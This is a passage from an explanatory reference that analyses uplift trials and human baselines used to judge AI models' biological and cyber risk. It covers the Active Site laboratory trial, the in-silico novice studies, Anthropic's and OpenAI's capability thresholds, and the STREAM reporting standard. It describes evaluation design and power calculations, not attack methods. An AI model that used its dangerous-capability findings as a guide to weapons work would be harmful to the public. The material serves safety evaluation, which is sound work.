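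OpenAI acknowledged much of this, writing that 100 participants could reveal only very large effects. With 25 people in each group, an effect would have to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the trial to detect it 80% of the time, even without the correction (this reference's own calculation). OpenAI also noted that significance tests mainly guard against false alarms, but that in a safety test, missing a danger could be far worse than raising one.

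The argument about significance also did not cover how much uplift would be dangerous. A gain of 0.88 points could be real but harmless if the people who gained it could not carry out what they had written. A smaller gain could matter a lot if it helped one capable person overcome their last obstacle. OpenAI wrote that it did not know where to set the threshold for dangerous uplift.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

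*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial that asked participants to do laboratory work, which neither of the 2024 studies did. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions totaling 156 hours.

To qualify as novices, participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques, but many of them knew some biology. Half of the 153 participants came from biological fields, and four-fifths were undergraduates.

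The participants worked alone, with materials chosen for safety, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed the core sequence, and finishing all three was the main outcome. Participants received goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

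All participants received four hours of training in using AI before Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to a group. The 76 people in the control arm could use search engines, YouTube, databases and online textbooks, and could read discussion forums but not post. The other 77 could use the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests turned off.

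Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

### How large an effect the trial could find

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence. With about 75 people in each group, those rates would have given the trial a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. Subject experts and skilled forecasters also guessed too high, at 12% and 27%.

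The power that the trial really had depends on the control arm's actual rate of 6.6%. For two groups of *n* people with true success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when

*n* ≈ [1.645 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 1.645 sets the 5% standard of significance, and 0.842 sets the 80% power. If *p*₁ is 0.066 and *p*₂ is 0.20, *n* comes to 78, almost exactly the size of the trial's groups. AI would thus have had to triple the completion rate, to about 20%, for the trial to have a good chance of noticing. Because so few people finished, the team used a stricter exact test, which raises the requirement to about 22%. (These are this reference's own calculations, as are the other power figures below unless a source is named.)

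For smaller effects, Hong and colleagues estimated the statistical power at about 36% if AI doubled the odds of finishing and 73% if it tripled them. Completion rates would then be roughly 12% and 18%. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.4% would take more than 1,000 people in each group.

Requiring three successes in a row made the problem worse. If each task had a 40% success rate without AI and 50% with it, and success on one didn't affect the others, the chance of finishing all three would rise from 6.4% to 12.5%. AI would be giving useful help at every stage, but a trial of this size would fail to detect the increase about two times out of three.

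The AI group's own completion rate is more informative than the comparison between groups. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% (this reference's own calculation). AI access therefore did not enable most novices of this kind to finish the work in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. The trial gives much weaker evidence about whether AI made success somewhat more likely, which would matter if very many people had access.

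### Progress short of completion

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (p = 0.025).

There are two reasons to be careful with that result. Leaving out people who missed sessions can unbalance groups that were comparable at the start. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing four tasks, because they considered each one a separate skill. Under the rule OpenAI used in 2024, each task would have needed a p-value below 0.0125, and the cell culture result would not have met that threshold.

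The team had also chosen a milestone within each task before the trial began, and more people with AI reached it in every task except virus production. The researchers later divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people with AI than without it completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so an early advantage carries through the rest. Using statistical models, the team estimated a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

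Finally, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related. The result is still probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

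### Describing instead of testing

Some researchers think that trials like these should not aim for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. They had three days to complete a common laboratory procedure and could attempt it twice.

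On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favorable to it would occur about 26% of the time (this reference's own calculation). After the second attempt, four people with AI had finished. The paper's text gives three for the group without AI, but its counts add up to two, a discrepancy equal to 20% of the group.

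Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense in such studies because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend dividing the work into segments, measuring success at each one, and recording in detail how people use the AI. In their own study, nearly everyone succeeded on the first day, and everyone who reached the third day finished it. The groups differed on the second day, when three of five people succeeded with AI and one of four without. In preliminary work, the team noticed that an earlier version of the AI kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

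Developers can use observations like these to see where AI helps or fails, and collecting them doesn't require 150 participants. But developers can't use them to estimate how likely uplift is in general, and readers will probably turn "three of five" into "60%" whatever the researchers advise. A study can also combine description with testing, as Hong and colleagues did when they ran a formal test and recorded progress through 22 steps.

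Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete, because a trial can't show a benefit from AI if everyone succeeds without it. Their own task turned out to be too easy, though experts had helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the control arm's results. In the Active Site trial, the core sequence was so hard that hardly anyone finished it, even with AI. A useful task is one that most people can't complete without AI but some can with it, and researchers can't easily identify such tasks in advance.

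### Novices on computer-based tasks

In the same month as the Active Site results, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect. Its participants worked at a computer, not in a laboratory, on eight sets of biology tasks, including the virology test on which experts average about 22%.

A novice in this study was someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered all the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, worked on longer design and programming tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for a typical question to 13 hours for the longest exercise.

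The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, by 4.16. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times (this reference's own calculation). That is still a big improvement, but "4.16 times more accurate" overstates it, and later writers have repeated the phrase.

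On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts had taken four of the eight task sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. The exception was a test of molecular biology methods, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

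However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 1.5 hours on the same tests. Novices without AI hardly improved their scores with more time, but a virologist might gain more from an extra hour because they would know what to look for. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison does not test whether novices with AI would match experts with AI.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the AI models without any human user:

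| Test | Novices with AI | AI models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology methods | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

On the molecular biology test, people working with models scored roughly half what the models scored alone. People and models together did clearly better than models alone only on Humanity's Last Exam, and that result rests on 18 questions, some of which participants had found online in full.

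The ten people who answered the written questions are also a small group to represent novices. Each worked both with and without AI, which makes the comparison fairer because a strong participant raises both scores, but it does not make the group more typical. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to struggle with a hard question for 1.5 hours. That probably lowered scores more without AI, so some of the measured uplift may reflect differences in effort.

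### Why the results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, puts the two results side by side and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The type of work is probably a large part of the explanation, but the studies differed in other ways too:

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153 | 57, of whom 10 answered the written questions |
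| Work | Laboratory tasks | Questions and computer tasks |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Main outcome | Finishing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Result without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Result with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The odds ratio for finishing the laboratory sequence is about 0.8, against 4.16 in the computer-based study, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Even in cell culture, where AI helped most clearly, the odds ratio was about 1.8 (these are this reference's own calculations).

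A novice taking a written test only has to recognize the model's correct answer and copy it down, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry it out. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

Partial help also affects the outcome measures differently. Useful advice on half of a set of questions earns a participant about half the marks, but someone who gets useful advice on half the steps of a laboratory task may still fail it, and then counts the same as a person who never started. If Zhang and colleagues had counted only participants who got three hard questions right in a row, very few would have succeeded in either group.

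Extra time may let people without AI catch up. The control group in the laboratory trial could search, fail and try again for eight weeks. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, so a shorter trial might have found a larger difference. For the hardest tasks, more time could instead widen the difference, because people who had got further with AI might have gone on to finish.

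The two teams used models of about the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better AI cannot explain the larger effect. But a model's mistakes do more harm in a laboratory than on a test. A model that is right half the time greatly helps a user who would otherwise score 5% on a test, while one piece of bad advice in a long laboratory procedure can waste days. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI requested their first materials sooner than the control arm but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

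For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and a colleague from SecureBio and RAND analyzed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. This suggests that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to learn from text, was not the only barrier, although many people had used it to explain the disappointing results. Hong and colleagues' results also suggest this, because cell culture, which they had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, was the easiest of the three core tasks.

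### How well people use the models

If models alone score higher than novices who use them, the novices may be asking poor questions, rejecting correct answers or accepting wrong ones. Karpathy's colleagues had the same difficulty with GoogLeNet's suggestions in 2014. A trial measures the uplift that a particular group of people got from a model, which can be much less than the model could provide.

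About half of Zhang and colleagues' participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. But trusting a model without checking it is sensible only when the model is usually correct. In the laboratory, the models were often wrong, so users who followed them more closely might have done worse.

Practice with AI does not seem to be enough. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study had experience testing language models, and all of those in Hong and colleagues' study had four hours of training. In the laboratory, AI use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per person, and heavier users were not significantly more successful in cell culture. In 2024, OpenAI also found no effect of earlier experience with language models, although its groups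 were small. People may need to know more biology, or models may need to get better at identifying what a beginner has misunderstood.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, participants with AI came to think that it helped them less, while those in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Keeping the control arm free of AI

The resources given to the control group can matter as much as the AI. In their longest exercise, a virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices scored 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. This was the only one of the eight task sets on which AI did not help. The researchers think that much of AI's usual advantage came from finding the right source, which participants already had in this exercise. The exercise also had other problems, including a section missing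 from the instructions, so this is only one possible explanation.

Researchers also have to keep people in the control arm from using AI, which gets harder as companies add it to search engines and other ordinary software. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, but four of the 76 people in the control arm later said they had occasionally used AI, and others may have used it without admitting it. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

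OpenAI had a proctor watch its experts' screens and took away their phones. Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told control participants to use a search page without AI summaries, but could track AI use only on their own platform.

Secret use of AI by the control arm makes uplift look smaller. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 5% to 17%, and a quarter of the control arm uses it. The control arm would then average 8%, and the ratio of the two arms' accuracy would fall from 3.4 to 2.1 (this reference's own calculation).

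Even a perfectly enforced ban could make the control arm's score too low and the uplift too high, because people who have lost a familiar tool may search less well than people who never relied on it. In early 2024, about half of OpenAI's student participants already used language models every day. Participants also know which group they are in, which could affect how hard they try. In the laboratory trial, at least, both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration.

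### Newer models

The laboratory participants used models from the summer of 2025. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released better models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice has become more accurate since then. In one of their examples, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method for a task, and a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

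Better advice would remove one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues' participants faced. It could help many more of them finish, because a single early mistake had often blocked everything that followed. But the novices would still have to do the work by hand, so no one can tell from the advice alone how many more would finish.

As of early December 2026, no group outside the AI developers appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The available comparisons come mainly from developers, such as Anthropic's study of biologists with Claude Mythos Preview, and they test written plans. A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would need tasks that more people can finish or several times as many participants. With the same tasks and 250 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the completion rate from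 6.6%.

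## 2026: how developers turn human comparisons into risk thresholds

AI developers use human comparisons to help decide how dangerous a new model is and which safeguards it needs. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, describes two levels of concern for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to create a new weapon far more harmful than past catastrophes like COVID-19.

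Neither definition contains a number, so Anthropic runs a set of tests and sets a threshold, called a "benchmark of notable capability", for most of them. Crossing a threshold counts as evidence about CB-1 or CB-2 but is not conclusive.

### Eighteen ways to fail

In one test, PhD biologists with no background in weapons or defense had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. There were 18 possible critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if participants using Mythos Preview had averaged fewer than 1.8 of them.

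| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Days to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier round) | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 attempts | | 4.0 |

Six more biologists had only the internet. Their protocols were significantly worse than those written with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. (The earlier round had its own control arm of 11.)

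An average from six people can move a lot when one of them changes. Suppose the six had 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 critical failures, for an average of 7.5 and a 95% interval of about 6.4 to 8.6. If a stronger biologist with three failures had taken the place of the weakest, the average would have been 6.5 and the interval about 4.5 to 8.5. One person would have lowered the average by a whole failure and nearly doubled the width of the interval. (The scores are invented, and the calculations are this reference's own.)

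The real results also give reason for caution about small groups. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, though the newer model is unlikely to have been worse at this task. The Opus 4.6 group had only three days and consisted of different people, and either could explain the difference. That difference is almost half the 2.3-failure gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

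None of this could have changed whether Mythos Preview crossed the threshold, because the threshold depends only on how well people do with the model. The control arm supports the separate claim that the model helps. The 12 protocols had about 52 critical failures in total, and an average below 1.8 would have required 21 or fewer. No single participant could have made up that difference, even by going from 18 failures to none (this reference's own calculation).

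The threshold was also strict. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so to meet the threshold, the average participant would have had to do better than the best one did. If the 18 possible critical failures were equally likely and independent, about 15% of protocols from a group exactly at the threshold would have none. At the actual average of 4.3 critical failures, less than 1% would (both percentages are this reference's own calculations).

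An average can hide individual successes, which is a drawback when the concern is that somebody might succeed. If three of the 12 biologists had written flawless protocols and the other nine had made five critical failures each, the average would have been 3.75, and the result would not have counted as notable. The share of participants with no critical failures would be a better warning sign, though an imprecise one with only 12 people.

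### Ten people and no control arm

In the second trial, ten biologists with PhDs had Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe, which external experts then graded. The rule was the opposite of the first trial's. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one plan was both substantially improved by the model and credible enough to carry out, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard.

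Under a rule like this, the number of participants affects the outcome. If each person had a 10% chance of producing such a plan, ten people would cross the threshold about 65% of the time and five people about 41% of the time. Nor do ten failures show that success is very rare, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. (These are this reference's own calculations.)

Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but the system card describes no group that worked without the model. The graders had to judge from experience how much the model had contributed to each plan. They also judged the results to be in line with those from earlier models. Such judgments can be useful, but this trial could not show uplift as a measured difference between two groups.

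Anthropic contrasts these plans with those of experts in a separate exercise, who could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Those experts also used the model, but they rated their own plans, whereas outsiders rated the ten biologists' plans. Some of the apparent difference between experts and non-experts may therefore come from who rated the plans.

In the experts' exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help on a scale of human skill from 0 to 4. A 1 is comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years of experience, a 3 to a knowledgeable specialist and a 4 to a world-leading expert. Anthropic treats a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

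These ratings compare the model with people the experts remember or imagine, and nobody takes a test. One expert pointed out a weakness in this method. Several experts had found that the model helped most in the subjects they knew least about, which may partly be because they could not recognize its mistakes there.

### Job candidates as a human baseline

The test of biological sequence design has a more conventional human baseline. Dyno Therapeutics tested 57 people from what Anthropic calls the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and scored the models by the same rules. People competing for a job have good reason to try hard, which removes one common cause of low human scores.

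Participants spent two to three hours studying a small set of measurements, predicting the results for other sequences and proposing new sequences of their own. Models had eight attempts of two hours each. A model's average score over those attempts had to exceed the 75th percentile of the human scores to pass the first threshold, and the best human score to pass the second.

Mythos Preview passed the first threshold on both prediction and design, and it beat the 90th percentile on prediction. It did not pass the second threshold on either. Anthropic concluded that the model can match the top performers in the US job market on a comparable task of this length.

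The first threshold is easy to interpret, since about 14 of the 57 people scored above it. The second requires a model's average score to reach the best human score, so a single lucky attempt is not enough. If human scores follow a bell curve, the best of 57 people will typically score about 2.3 standard deviations above the human average (this reference's own calculation), partly through luck on the day. In later tests that Anthropic reported in June, one of Claude Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best human design score, but the model's average fell short. Such a strict threshold makes sense for showing that a model is reliably better than anyone in the group, but less sense as a warning. A user can run a model many times, although picking out the best design may require laboratory work.

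### Why the reference is 2023

Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". This fixed reference makes a large change measurable even if it happens in small steps. Suppose people without AI make ten critical failures and each of five successive models removes one more. Each model would look only slightly better than the last, but people using the fifth would make half as many failures as people without AI.

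The drawback is that nobody can recruit a control group from 2023. Participants recruited in 2026 may come across AI-written pages or miss a tool they are used to, so it is hard to say whether the measured uplift is too high or too low.

A fixed reference also measures only how much AI as a whole has changed the risk since 2023, which matters for deciding what safeguards models in general should have. It does not isolate the risk a company adds by releasing another model, because an attacker might already have access to others that are nearly as good.

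### What the later system cards changed

In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that its CB-2 threshold, read literally, already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made researchers more productive and this was a kind of "significant help". By the time it released Claude Mythos 5 in June, it had rewritten the threshold as a comparison with human experts. Under the new wording, a model meets CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

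The tests no longer included the protocol trial, and the trial of catastrophic plans used teams of three instead of individuals. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, someone with operational expertise and a skilled user of language models. All five teams had the model, but their plans still had critical gaps.

A new chemistry trial did have a control arm. Seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet, and Anthropic reported significant uplift. With groups this small, a single person can decide the result. If all seven chemists with the model outscored all three without it, chance alone would produce this outcome about once in 120 trials. If one of the three had instead come first overall while the other two came last, chance would produce a result at least as favorable to the model about 26% of the time. (These are this reference's own calculations, using a one-sided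 rank test.)

Anthropic's strongest evidence for CB-2 capability came from an exercise in protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, three plant disease specialists and three generalists, each spent 16 hours working with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

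This inference has two problems. If the six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance (this reference's own calculation). And because every team had the model, the exercise cannot show that specialists would have beaten generalists without it. Perhaps they would have, since the task was in their field. But to test whether AI closed that gap, the exercise also needed generalists and specialists working without AI, so that the size of the gap could be estimated.

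The graders also estimated that the teams' work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The average estimate, 72.5 days, is about 36 times the two working days the teams had (this reference's own calculation). Nobody timed people on this task, and such estimates had been far off for some of the software problems METR checked.

In September, Anthropic reported that it had repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, using two specialists and three generalists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model lets generalists close most of the expertise gap, while specialists keep a small advantage because they notice technical details that the model misses. Together, the two exercises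 are better evidence that the groups perform about equally than either is alone, but they involved only 11 biologists in total.

None of the human-run tests described for Mythos 5.1 had a group working without the model. Anthropic says it may leave out demanding studies such as uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its assessment. This sensibly saves experts' time, but it also means that the control arms shrank from six biologists in April to three chemists in June and none in September, while the judgments about CB-2 became harder. Anthropic decided that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called the decision on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than earlier ones.

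The older thresholds, based on the 57 job candidates and the virologists' average, survived these changes.

### OpenAI's higher marks

OpenAI also uses expert scores in biology, but it sets most of its thresholds at the 80th percentile of the experts instead of the average. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests for the "High" level, which covers meaningful help for novices who want to create known threats. Astra refused to answer in many cases, and the last column counts these refusals as correct answers.

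| Test | Source of the threshold | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Experts' consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Anthropic uses the average score of the same virologists on the same questions, but a model that scored 25% would cross Anthropic's threshold and miss OpenAI's. On ProtocolQA, the 19 scientists' average was presumably below their 80th percentile of 54%, and so more than 25 points below the 79% that experts averaged on the multiple-choice version.

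A high percentile from a small group also depends on very few people. On TroubleshootingBench, only two or three of the 12 scientists would be above the 80th percentile. If one of them had not taken part, the threshold could have changed noticeably.

Counting refusals as correct answers can overstate Astra's ability, since it might not have been able to answer all the questions it refused. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, this rule raised Astra's score from 38 to 54, above the threshold of 48, or 80%. Astra also passes the threshold if the 16 refused questions are left out, as SecureBio does with refusals, because it got 38 of the remaining 44 right, or 86% (these are this reference's own calculations).

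For the more serious "Critical" level in biology, OpenAI relies on tests in which models predict the results of unpublished experiments. It has no human scores for these tests. It set three of the four thresholds partly by asking 14 outside experts what score should cause concern. OpenAI writes that setting these thresholds is difficult and calls them preliminary. Astra exceeded three of the four, and OpenAI treats it as "High" as a precaution. On predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, where a perfect score is 1.

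### A threshold with no human score

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is based on what a model can do, not on how it compares with people. *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can find zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about, and build working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach this level.

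The evidence included attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts supervised the work but could not offer Astra any ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Judging whether the exploits worked did not require knowing how long a skilled attacker would have taken.

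This kind of threshold avoids the problem of weak or unrepresentative baseline participants, but it still requires judgment about what "many" and "hardened" mean. In Irregular's tests, Astra found serious new flaws in real products, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts, however, had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and operating system. Someone relying mainly on Irregular's results could reasonably have hesitated to call the model Critical.

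Biology has no equally direct test. Nobody can safely build a weapon to find out whether a plan works, and Anthropic acknowledges it could not test the biological designs Mythos 5 produced. Comparisons with people partly substitute for this missing evidence. If a model gives advice as good as a specialist's, and specialists are known to succeed, its advice is probably dangerous.

Developers can also act without any threshold. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its cybersecurity abilities, although its policy did not require this.

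### Which way a weak baseline errs

The effect of a weak human baseline on a safety test depends on the participants' role. A weak baseline made the program look better on ImageNet, and in a safety test it can make a model seem dangerous sooner. In that case, developers who could find only a few tired or poorly equipped participants would err on the side of caution.

| Threshold | What people supply | Effect of weaker people |
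|---|---|---|
| Average score on virology questions | The score to beat | Earlier alarm |
| 75th percentile on sequence design | The score to beat | Earlier alarm |
| Fewer than 1.8 critical failures in a protocol | Work done with the model | Later alarm |
| One credible plan for a catastrophe | Work done with the model | Later alarm |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | No score | No effect |

In the first two cases, weaker people lower the threshold. In the next two, people use the model, and weaker users' mistakes make it look safer. Anthropic's protocol trial therefore works in the opposite direction from ImageNet's baseline. Less capable biologists in the group using the model would have moved it further from the threshold of 1.8. In the control group, they would have made the model seem more helpful without bringing it closer to that threshold.

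If a threshold were set on the difference between two groups, an unusually strong control arm would shrink the uplift, as would users who ask the model poor questions. In a properly randomized trial, though, both groups come from the same pool, so recruiting weaker people affects both and could raise or lower the uplift. People who know little may have the most to gain from a model, or they may be unable to finish the task with any kind of help, which is largely what happened in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

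Anthropic could partly check whether its participants were using Mythos Preview badly, because it also ran five attempts in which the model worked alone with extra tools. Those attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the 4.3 for biologists using the model, so removing the human users revealed little hidden ability. A highly skilled user might still have done better than either. Anthropic wrote in June that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes both scientific knowledge and experience with language models, so adding experts in AI use to the teams was a good response.

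The version of the model tested can delay an alarm, just as its users can. Anthropic's human trials use versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. In September, Anthropic suspected that some of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses were worse in this version than in the final one, so testers may have seen a slightly less capable model than the one the company released.

Whether an early alarm is a problem depends on what the threshold is for. Some thresholds are meant to rule a danger out, so a model that scores below them is probably safe. Others are meant to rule it in, so a model that scores above them probably has the dangerous ability. A score below a low human baseline, such as the virologists' average, is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a score above it is much weaker evidence that the model has it. Ruling a danger in requires a demanding threshold,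 so a strong human baseline helps.

Anthropic's threshold of 1.8 critical failures is demanding, so meeting it would have been strong evidence that the model could guide people through the written part of a very difficult task. The actual result, 4.3, missed the threshold but does not show that the model is safe, and Anthropic still applied the safeguards it uses for models that may have CB-1 capability.

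Rule-out tests also stop working once models pass them. Anthropic had used a set of AI research tasks to show that its models were not close to automating its own research. In one task, the model had to make a piece of software run faster, and a 200-fold speedup counted as equal to eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 399-fold, and it exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on every task in the set. Anthropic concluded that the set no longer provided evidence that a model fell short, so it turned to other evidence, including staff reports about the model's weaknesses. Since February 2026, Anthropic has placed less emphasis in its risk policy on labeling tests as rule-in or rule-out, but readers still need to know which kind of conclusion a test could support.

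OpenAI's decision about Astra went through both stages. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI said it believed Astra had reached the Critical level. The first decision needed less evidence because pausing unnecessarily would have delayed the company's work somewhat, while wrongly continuing could have exposed other people's computers to attack.

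Early alarms can also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate security work at first. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but it still restricted advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same model. When a request triggers those restrictions in Anthropic's apps, an older, less capable model answers instead, even if the user is a biologist with no harmful purpose.

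## 2025 and 2026: rules for reporting a human baseline, tried on old and new studies

Two sets of rules now cover what developers and researchers should disclose about their human comparisons, one mainly for tests that a model takes alone and the other for trials with people.

### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues published their STREAM standard in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Three of its 28 criteria apply to any chemical or biological test that has a human baseline:

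- **People:** how many took part, what qualified them and how the evaluators recruited them. For "experts", the developer must give their field and their education or experience.
- **Scores:** how well they did, how uncertain that figure is, and how their test differed from the model's. For example, people may have answered only questions in their own field.
- **Conditions:** how much time and which tools they had, what incentive they had to do well, and how long they actually spent.

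Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one point. The standard's example answers are short. In one, fictional experts have eight hours and can use the internet but not AI. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

The developer's own report has to include all of this, even if another organization tested the people and published the details elsewhere. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview refers readers to earlier cards for details of the virology test, and Anthropic would get no credit for that.

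A developer without a human baseline has to explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most good reasons to be of two kinds. Testing people may be infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or it may reveal little, for instance because earlier models already scored far above experts. The developer must also offer another way to interpret the score, such as a more capable model's results or an expert panel's agreement on what score would be worrying.

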